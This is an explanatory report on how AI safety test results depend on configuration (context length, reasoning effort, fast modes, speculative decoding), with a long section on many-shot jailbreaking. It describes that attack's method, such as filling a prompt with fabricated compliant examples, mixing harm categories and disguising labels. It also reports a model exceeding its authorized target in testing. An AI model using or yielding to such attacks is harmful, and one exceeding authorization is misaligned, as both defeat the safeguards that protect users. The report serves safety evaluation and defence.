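# Safety evaluation of AI models with very long context windows and faster inference

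## Context windows, reasoning effort and the three ways to make a model faster

Safety evaluation tests how a language model behaves when a request or situation gives it the chance to do harm. Testers send the model prompts, read the answers and count the failures, such as instructions for making a weapon, or a command that an AI agent had no permission to run. Most tests use short prompts and leave the model on its default setting. But paying customers can submit close to a million tokens of text, choose how much the model reasons before it answers, and in some cases buy the same model at two or three speeds.

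A *configuration* is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) plus everything the developer or user sets when the model runs: input length, amount of reasoning, speed tier, numerical precision, hardware and safety filters. Each safety test measures one configuration. Whether the result also holds for another is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how the two differ.

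### Tokens, context windows and memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, input and output together. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, divides this into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Conversions into pages vary. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives about 1,500 A4 pages for a million tokens.

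To produce a new token, the model uses attention to draw on the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which is a list of numbers that works as a label, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The model compares a query from the current position with all the keys, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. An instruction at the start of a long prompt therefore shares this fixed total weight with everything that follows it.

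In full attention, every token is compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some models make fewer comparisons. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, alternates full layers with local ones, in which each token attends only to a neighbourhood of nearby tokens. *Primers • Gemma 4* explains that the work in a local layer grows with the length of the input times the size of the neighbourhood, rather than with the square of the length. With a neighbourhood of 1,000 tokens and an input of a million, a local layer makes hundreds of times fewer comparisons than a full one. But no single local layer can connect a request at the end of such a long prompt with a rule at the beginning.

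The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again for each new token. The cache's size per token is 2 (one key and one value) × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads × the size of each head × the bytes per number. For example, in a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up about 246 kilobytes. A 2,000-token prompt then needs about half a gigabyte, and a million-token prompt needs about 246 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip usually holds. Companies that serve long inputs therefore have a strong reason to shrink the cache, though either of the two ways to do this can change what the model writes. They can drop some of the cache's entries, or they can use quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits and introduces some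 rounding error.

For customers, the cache is mostly a discount. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends storing a long input once and asking many questions about it, because each request then costs less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and doubles that rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A 1,000-token test prompt therefore costs one cent and a 900,000-token prompt costs $18, which partly explains why safety tests are short. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is cheaper, but its standard prices still apply only below 272,000 input tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

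### The advertised window and the usable one

A model that accepts a million tokens may not work well at that length. One common check is MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the answer to a specified one, such as the sixth of eight. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% on the eight-request version when the conversation runs from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 73.8% from 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% and 96.3%, so its accuracy drops much less with length on this task. But OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning level, and a customer using a lower setting may get worse results. The prompt also specifies exactly what to look for, so a high MRCR score is weak evidence that a model would notice an unannounced harmful passage somewhere in 800,000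 tokens.

Even the advertised number is occasionally wrong. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a model with a documented input limit of 1,048,576 tokens rejected anything above 131,072. Newer models also don't always have larger windows. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, lists 2 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1 million for the later Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models.

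Long jobs can outlast any context window. When the window fills up, many systems use compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary. This loses some information, and OpenAI concedes that each compaction can omit details such as why an earlier fix failed. It has given GPT-6 Astra an experimental alternative in Codex, the company's coding tool, where the model keeps notes and can search its earlier windows. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens with the help of its own notes. Compaction poses a safety problem when the user states a restriction, such as "do not touch the production database", only once near the start of the session, because the restriction is then kept only if the summary includes it.

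### Refusals, jailbreaks and guardrails

In the later stages of training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples in which the right answer is a refusal, or by rewarding refusals and penalizing compliance while it practises. The model can learn to distinguish between closely related requests. For instance, the launch version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for weaknesses and patches them, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is desirable only for harmful requests, so testers usually measure the rate on harmless ones too.

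A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. It may hide the request in a story, a code or a large amount of other text. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden output. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. The model did not necessarily refuse the other 170. Some of those answers may be garbled, off-topic or too vague to help anyone, and such answers could well become more common when the input is very long. Readers can mistake them for compliance if a study reports only refusals, or for refusals if it reports only attack success.

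Developers often add guardrails, which are separate classifiers that check a model's input or output for harmful content. Two products can have the same capabilities but different guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, members of a restricted programme get the Mythos model, which has the same capabilities as the Fable model but comes without the safety classifiers. Safeguards can also depend on how a customer reaches the model. When OpenAI's monitors flag a GPT-6 Astra task, a user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) the task stops.

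### The same weights, served faster

Companies use the word "faster" for three different products. The first keeps the model's weights the same but changes the system that runs them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell this as a "fast mode". Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the normal output speed on Claude Opus 5.5 at twice the standard price, and Anthropic promises that it is the same model, with no change in intelligence or capabilities. It mainly speeds up the output and does much less to shorten the wait for the first token, so a user who submits a very long document still waits while the model reads it. OpenAI also promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed with its *Fast mode*, which was called Priority processing until July 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, it promises up to twice the speed at twice the price.

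Neither description explains the engineering. When Anthropic's version first appeared, the software engineer Sean Goedecke guessed in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that it runs on smaller batches. A chip normally processes many customers' requests together, which is economical but slows each request, and a customer who pays more can share the chip with fewer others. A reader of the essay suggested heavier use of speculative decoding instead, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them at once. Goedecke thought that was possible too, and the question is still open. The method matters for safety because some of these methods are lossless, meaning they leave the model's output probabilities unchanged, while others are lossy and change them. Earlier safety results should still hold after a lossless speed-up, apart from small rounding effects,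 but a lossy one requires new tests.

Different hardware gives a much larger speedup. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Ordinary chips spend much of their time fetching weights from outside memory. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of fast memory on it, so the weights can stay on the chips while tokens pass through layers spread over several wafers. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that Ultrafast finished GDPval, a benchmark of office work, 5.6 times sooner than the standard tier with no loss of quality. This comparison is relevant because both tiers run the same model. In the other headline result, Ultrafast answered 2,500 exam questions in about 11 hours and Claude Fable 5 took 78, but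 this compares two different models and cannot show whether Ultrafast matches standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests measure the quality of work, not refusals.

Speed may also matter even if the output is identical. A model that writes 750 tokens a second produces 100,000 tokens in a little over two minutes, compared with about half an hour at a fourteenth of that speed. A person or monitor overseeing an agent has correspondingly less time to step in at the higher speed.

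### The same weights, reasoning less

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and generating these reasoning tokens takes time and money. The reasoning effort setting controls how much they reason. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from low to max. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model, Google Cloud lists low, medium and high. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as relative allowances that cap the depth of reasoning, not as guaranteed numbers of tokens, so "high" on one model need not resemble "high" on another.

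Default reasoning effort differs even within one company. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the default as high for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so a tester who leaves all four on their defaults tests them at two different settings. Some models also let the user switch reasoning off, entirely or in part. Users can't turn it off entirely for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Anthropic provides a setting that removes the reasoning at the start and keeps it between tool calls.

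Making a model faster by reducing its reasoning effort raises a more direct safety question than changing its hardware does. The weights are the same, but the model goes through fewer reasoning steps before it answers. Those steps may help it recognize that an innocent-looking request is part of something harmful, or they may just as well lead it to talk itself into complying. Speed benchmarks can't show which effect is stronger, so it has to be tested by experiment.

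### A smaller model under a related name

The third product, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, is a different model. OpenAI released it in February 2026, and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It also runs on Cerebras chips and writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. At launch it had a 128,000-token context window and accepted only text. Unlike the full model, it makes minimal edits and does not run tests unless the user asks. Judging from personal use and not measurement, Goedecke found it clearly less capable than the full model and prone to confused tool calls. Goedecke's essay nonetheless treats Spark as OpenAI's "fast mode" and compares it with Anthropic's, which shows how easily buyers confuse a different model with a faster version of the same one.

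Other model families also include smaller, faster models, with less confusing names. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI previews ‘Ultrafast’ GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 14 times faster*, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, with Luna focused on speed. Google Cloud's *Google models* recommends several Flash and Flash-Lite models for speed and low cost, and Anthropic has Claude Haiku. Because a smaller model has different weights, a safety result for the larger model is at best a reason to expect a similar result for the smaller one. OpenAI gave Spark the same safety training as its main models, but that training may not produce the same behaviour in a smaller network.

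### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

A window of about a million tokens is now standard at the three leading developers, and Anthropic offers it even on its cheapest current model. Gemini 4 Argon can now also write up to a million tokens in one response, up from a previous limit of 64,000, according to Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory*. Input, reasoning and output all share the same window (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*), so a long input leaves less room for the answer. Even with a short prompt, the model can now fill the window with its own text.

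| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) | Reasoning effort | Faster options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 | default high | no fast mode |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 | default medium | Fast mode, up to 2.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Fast mode, up to 2×; Ultrafast |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576, shared with the input | low, medium, high; default medium | separate Flash models |

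OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast from the GPT-5.6 preview to users of GPT-6 Astra. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens a second at ordinary speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Why the configuration belongs in the result

Published comparisons already mix configurations. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it had run Astra at the xhigh setting and Fable at the maximum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had removed nine on which a fallback model had taken part. Safety figures also have to be read with the configuration in mind. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, but it was tested without the safeguards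 that surround it in production. The company adds that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users see, because the instructions and tools differ.

A configuration can also change without any action by the user. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests back to standard speed. On Anthropic's own API, a fast mode request to the older Claude Opus 4.6 with the right beta header succeeds but runs at standard speed. Both companies include the speed used in each response, and a tester who does not save that field cannot be sure afterwards which speed was tested.

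With five effort levels, three speeds and four input lengths (say 1,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 900,000 tokens), GPT-6 Astra would have 60 configurations if customers can combine them freely. Varying the guardrails or tools would add more. A test with short prompts at one effort level and one speed covers only one of the 60. Testing them all is expensive, so evaluators need a basis for deciding which of the other 59 are likely to behave differently.

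## What theory predicts about longer inputs and faster decoding

Simple mathematical models help narrow down which configurations are likely to behave differently. Two of them predict that a prompt pushing a model towards behaviour its training suppressed will succeed if it is long enough. Another predicts that a single instruction loses influence as the text around it grows. One common method for faster decoding provably leaves a model's output probabilities exactly unchanged, but relaxing it slightly can more than triple the rate of harmful answers.

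### Why a long enough prompt can bring out a suppressed behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. One source, P₋, behaves badly in some particular respect, and the other, P₊, behaves well. The model gives any text s the probability

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s),

where α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Safety training makes α small. The prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, because text that the bad source was more likely to write is evidence for the bad source:

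odds of the bad source after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

The main assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much the bad source has already written, its next sentence must add more than some fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. Each such sentence therefore multiplies the odds by a factor of roughly e^β or more. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. They prove that a prompt of

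(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

can then push the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

Safety training affects this bound only through the logarithm of α, the bad source's weight. Cutting α a thousandfold adds about 6.9 to the bracket, so at β = 5 an attacker needs 1.4 more sentences. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, these ranges give a bound of one to seven sentences. Their fit for Llama 2 13B chat gave about three, close to the length at which the model actually misbehaved.

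The theorem therefore does not require a million tokens. The content of the prompt matters more than its length. A passage that both sources are equally likely to produce leaves the odds unchanged, however long it is, so harmless padding should have no effect under this theoretical model. A large window helps an attacker whose evidence is weak. If each sentence adds only 0.01 to the log odds, the bound for log 1/α = 18 is about 2,200 sentences. At 25 tokens a sentence, that is 55,000 tokens, which is more than many older models could process but a small part of a current window.

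The same framework predicts how some common defences affect the length of an attack that is guaranteed to work. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's text, this length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers at β = 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

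The theorem assumes that a language model contains a separate source of text that stays bad whatever the prompt. This is a strong assumption, because a model can give almost any string some probability without containing such a source. An attacker cannot sample from that source either. Wolf and colleagues used a model they had fine-tuned on the bad behaviour as a stand-in, and they tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are very different from weapons instructions. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence and leaves out guardrails such as classifiers, which may easily spot a prompt that a well-behaved source would almost never write.

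Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### How many examples it takes

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, model the process as repeated Bayesian updating. For two patterns, one in which the assistant complies and one in which it refuses, their law implies

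odds of the complying pattern after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ, with r = (a/b)^K.

Here *a* is the probability of an example under the complying pattern, *b* is its probability under the refusing pattern, and *K* is a fitted measure of how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose the prior odds are one in a million and each example multiplies them by 1.1. Reaching even odds then takes log(1,000,000)/log(1.1), or about 145 examples. If better safety training reduced the prior odds to one in a trillion, a million times lower, the attacker would need about 290 examples, only twice as many.

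The change is also abrupt. At the original odds, the complying pattern has a probability of about 0.01% after 50 examples, 1.4% after 100 and 99.5% after 200. A tester who stopped at 50 would probably conclude that the attack does not work.

If each example takes 200 tokens, 290 examples take up 58,000 tokens, and a million-token window has room for 5,000 examples. Reducing r protects the model far more than reducing the prior does. At r = 1.01 the attacker needs about 1,390 examples, and below about 1.003 the attack no longer fits in the window. These values of r are invented, and the real ones could be very different. In Wolf and colleagues' model with β = 5, a single sentence multiplies the odds by about 150.

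Experiments therefore need to establish whether training changes the prior or the learning rate. Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version started with a lower prior for unsafe behaviour but still behaved unsafely when given enough examples. The researchers also trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them to favour one. Light fine-tuning on examples of the favoured source mainly changed the prior, and did so more slowly in larger models. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed what the models had learned about each source, so training can affect more than the prior, at least in toy models.

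The law assumes that all examples are identical, so it describes average behaviour and cannot predict what happens when an attacker mixes topics or uses a few very persuasive examples. It also does not prove that language models are Bayesian. Across seven Gemma and Llama models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three rival curves, two of which are power laws like those other researchers have measured in many-shot jailbreaking. The choice of curve matters most for extrapolation. When Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data from the artificial sources, the Bayesian one predicted the rest best. For the real models, however, they had to discard the last 10% of the context window because many models got worse near its end, a decline that the Bayesian account does not explain.

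### Why one instruction loses weight in a long input

Attention offers a possible explanation, because its weights have to add up to one. Each attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, turns its match scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If one relevant token scores d points higher than each of N other tokens, its weight is

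w = e^d / (e^d + N).

The weight falls to one half when N reaches e^d, which for d = 10 is about 22,000 tokens.

| Score advantage d | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this attention dilution in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If all attention scores lie within a spread δ of each other, no token among n can have a weight above e^δ/n. They also show that the scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary are bounded, so in every head that looks at the whole input, the weight on each token must approach zero as the input grows.

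"Eventually" may mean at lengths beyond any real context window. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread, the most by which any token can lead another, in two Gemma models that read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. A head with an average spread would do no better than the first row of the table, but one with a spread of 32.7 could in principle keep almost all its weight on one token at a million tokens. An advantage of 10 is therefore plausible for a fairly sharp head, though these are small models from 2024.

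Real inputs also differ from the formula in that a few tokens score close to the relevant one while many score far lower. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the sharpening a head needs depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. For example, 1,000 tokens that trail the relevant one by only two points reduce its weight to 0.7%, even if all other tokens score far lower. A safety rule may therefore lose more attention weight to a long document full of similar rules than to the same amount of unrelated text.

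Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues observed dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name which of 256 documents answers a question, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Accuracy on web search questions dropped from 95.8% at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2% at a million. Yet individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. The one-head formula does not account for this, because a model has many heads, and a few with sharply focused attention may be enough if later layers use their output.

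The formula also assumes that d is fixed, but a model can learn or compute a sharper focus for longer inputs. If d grows as c × log N, the weight becomes N^c/(N^c + N), which stays close to one when c is above one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this idea on a lookup task with tables of cards. A fixed sharpness that was best for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, but one that rose with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size up to 364. Gollapudi and colleagues combined such scaling with a limit on how many documents some layers could attend to, and accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the level of a conventional search model. A larger model trained specifically for long inputs reached 16.0%.

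*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that they take no attention away from relevant ones. But sharper attention helps only if the right token has the highest score. In another experiment in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, networks trained on sets of at most 16 items had to find the highest-priority item among 4,096. With all their attention on the top-scoring item, they were right 36.3% of the time. Attention heads also differ in how much sharpening they need, so *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that applying the same correction to all of them is insufficient.

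The formula is therefore a reason to test frontier models on long inputs, but it predicts the size of the effect poorly. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, which shows that a current model can largely avoid the loss, at least when the prompt specifies what to find.

Dilution can also make a model more or less safe, depending on what loses weight. A diluted safety rule may no longer prevent a harmful answer. If a harmful request is diluted instead, the model may give no useful answer, or the request may get past a guardrail that would have caught it in a short prompt, an effect that experiments have measured. Dilution largely doesn't weaken many-shot jailbreaking, because the number of examples grows with the prompt. With k relevant tokens, the combined weight is k e^d/(k e^d + N). If 10,000 tokens in a million are relevant and d = 10, they receive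 more than 99% of the attention, while a single rule with the same advantage over the irrelevant text gets almost none.

### When faster decoding leaves the output unchanged

Whether speculative decoding is lossless depends on how the large target model checks the draft model's tokens. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed a strict rule for accepting draft tokens. Let p(x) be the target model's probability for the next token x, and q(x) the draft model's.

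1. The draft model samples a token x from q.
2. The system accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it rejects x, it samples a replacement from the tokens that the draft underrates, in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

The proof adds up the two ways in which a token can reach the output. The draft proposes x and the system accepts it with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The total probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these minima over all tokens. That is also the sum of max(0, p − q), the number by which step 3 divides to make its probabilities add up to one, so the two cancel. The replacement route therefore contributes p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and the total is

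min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x).

The argument applies again at each later position, given the tokens already accepted, so whole answers keep their probabilities too.

Suppose the next token either begins a refusal or begins to comply, and the target model refuses 95% of the time while the draft model refuses only 40%. The draft model proposes to comply 60% of the time, and the system accepts this with probability 0.05/0.60, or one in twelve, so the output complies 5% of the time. The system always accepts a drafted refusal (40%) and replaces every rejected proposal with a refusal (55%), so the output refuses 95% of the time, exactly like the target. A bad draft model therefore slows decoding but doesn't make the output less safe than the target's.

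Chen and colleagues state that the guarantee holds up to the rounding error of the hardware, and a single token changed by rounding can make two answers quite different. Testers should therefore compare failure rates over many prompts and not expect identical transcripts. The target in the proof is the model the server actually runs, so if the company has quantized that model or dropped part of its KV cache, strict decoding reproduces the altered model.

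### What a looser acceptance rule does

Every rejection slows decoding, so some systems accept more drafts than the strict rule allows. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that adds a constant to the acceptance probability. With a constant of 0.2, the system in the example accepts a drafted compliance with probability 0.083 + 0.2 = 0.283. Compliance rises from 5% to 0.60 × 0.283, or 17%. The increase equals the constant times the draft model's probability of complying, as long as the acceptance probability stays below one. A draft model that refuses as often as the target would cause no increase, and one that refuses more often could reduce compliance.

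Leviathan and colleagues propose a different relaxation, which uses a lenience factor l between 0 and 1 and accepts a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/(l × q(x))). No token's output probability can then exceed 1/l times its target probability. In a translation test, lowering l from 1 to 0.1 raised the speedup from 2.5 to 5 times. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) also analyses rules that accept any draft token from an allowed set, such as all tokens with at least 5% of the top token's probability. Within that set, the output follows the draft's probabilities.

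The table applies these rules to a draft that complies 60% of the time.

| Acceptance rule | Compliance if the target complies 5% of the time | Compliance if the target complies once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Add 0.2 | 17% | 12% |
| Lenience factor 0.5 | 10% | 0.0002% |
| Lenience factor 0.1 | 50% | 0.001% |
| Allowed set, 5% of the top token | 60% | 0% |

The rules differ most when the target model almost never complies. Adding a constant raises a one-in-a-million chance of compliance to 12%, while a lenience factor keeps rare tokens rare. With the allowed set, a small change in the target's probability can move compliance from zero to the draft model's 60%. The label "lossy" is therefore too broad for a safety claim, and an evaluator needs to know the exact rule and the draft model.

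Most tokens in an answer do not decide whether the model complies. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a model's output probabilities shift, any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most a sum over token positions. Each position contributes the size of the shift there multiplied by how much the choice of token there can change the final score. The first few tokens of an answer often settle whether it is a refusal, so errors there may do more damage than the same errors later. This could explain why lossy decoding weakened refusals more than it hurt ordinary tasks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

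Length and speed may also interact. *SharpDraft* (2026) addresses a decline in the share of accepted drafts during long generations. Under strict decoding, this decline slows the service but does not change its safety. Under a lossy rule, a draft that drifts further from the target also creates more opportunities to accept wrong tokens, so a lossy configuration that passes a test with short answers could fail late in a long agent session.

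## Experiments with many examples of bad behaviour in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking puts many invented examples of an AI complying with harmful requests before the real harmful question. It is the most direct test of whether a larger context window makes a model easier to attack. Researchers tried this with a few examples in 2023, when many windows held only about 4,000 tokens. Anil, Durmus and colleagues published the first systematic study with hundreds of examples, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, in 2024. They attacked some of the leading models of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, but later work still builds on the study's method.

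### The 2024 study

Writing hundreds of harmful answers by hand is slow, so Anil and colleagues generated them with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation, added the target question and sent everything as a single prompt. The basic attack requires API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert invented assistant turns.

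The target questions were requests for harmful help (violent or hateful text, deception, discrimination and regulated content), yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model answers with an insult. On Claude 2.0, the attack had no effect with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The team also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour. Other members of the team repeated the attack with their own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Against Claude 2.0, it succeeded more often than any other jailbreak in that benchmark.

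A safety test with five examples would therefore have missed the problem. A test with 256 examples could also miss a problem today, because a million-token window has room for about 14 times as many examples of the same length.

An attacker does not need examples of the particular harm they want. When the target questions were about deception, examples only of discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Someone who has no weapons instructions to copy could therefore try a varied collection of other harmful answers. The attack also appeared to become more effective when Anil and colleagues disguised the conversation by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "question" and "answer". Combining the attack with another jailbreak, which tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing,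 raised the success rate at every length they tested, so an attacker who combines methods can use a shorter prompt.

### The power law

Counting successful attacks reveals little while the success rate is still near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model considered a given harmful answer, and found that this followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

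P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after reading n examples. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a small probability into a large positive number, so a lower value means a stronger attack. E is the average over many target questions and selections of examples. C sets the curve's starting height, α determines how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is a floor that adding examples does not lower. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

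This measure can show an attack gaining strength before any harmful answer appears. But it tracks the probability of one exact answer, often a long one. That probability stays tiny even when the attack works, so the law does not give a success rate. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve directly to success rates, using several features of the prompt. Calibrated on some configurations, the curve predicted the success of text attacks in others with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. This could save testers some expensive runs, but predictions would be much less certain for prompts far longer than those used for calibration.

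The power law can also be used to estimate how much a larger window helps an attacker. Suppose K is zero and a developer extends the window from 8,000 tokens to a million, which makes room for 125 times as many examples. Training would have to raise C by a factor of 125^α to keep a harmful answer as improbable at the full window as it was before. For the illustrative values α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, that factor is about 1.6 and 11. If α were zero, the factor would be 1, because the extra examples would not help the attacker.

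Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks. As they gave Claude 2.0 more examples from six question sets, including trivia, logic and common sense, the correct answers became more probable according to a power law. They infer that the jailbreak probably uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. The evidence is indirect, since different mechanisms can produce similar curves, and Arora and colleagues later found that a Bayesian curve fits such data about as well as a power law. If the inference is right, a developer who enlarges the window so that customers can supply more examples also helps attackers, and a defence that blocks learning from examples would damage a useful feature.

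Among several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models were more vulnerable. They had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success. A larger model and a longer context window are therefore each a reason to repeat the test. The comparison held the type of training roughly constant, so it does not imply that today's large commercial models are easier to attack than small open ones, which may have weaker safety training.

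### What the early defences achieved

Ordinary safety training, whether on sample answers or by reinforcement learning, raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples and demonstrating or rewarding a harmless final answer. When they tested the fine-tuned model on up to 30 examples, C had risen again, while α and K had hardly changed. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, describes the effect as a delay, since harmful answers still appeared when the attacker used more examples.

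If the context window is fixed, a defence that only increases the number of examples an attack needs may be enough. Multiplying C by a factor f means the attacker needs f^(1/α) times as many examples. Doubling C requires four times as many at α = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many at α = 0.1, which may no longer fit in the window. But enlarging the window later removes some of this protection, and an attacker can also reduce it by adding a second jailbreak. Passing a test at 100,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that the same model would pass at a million.

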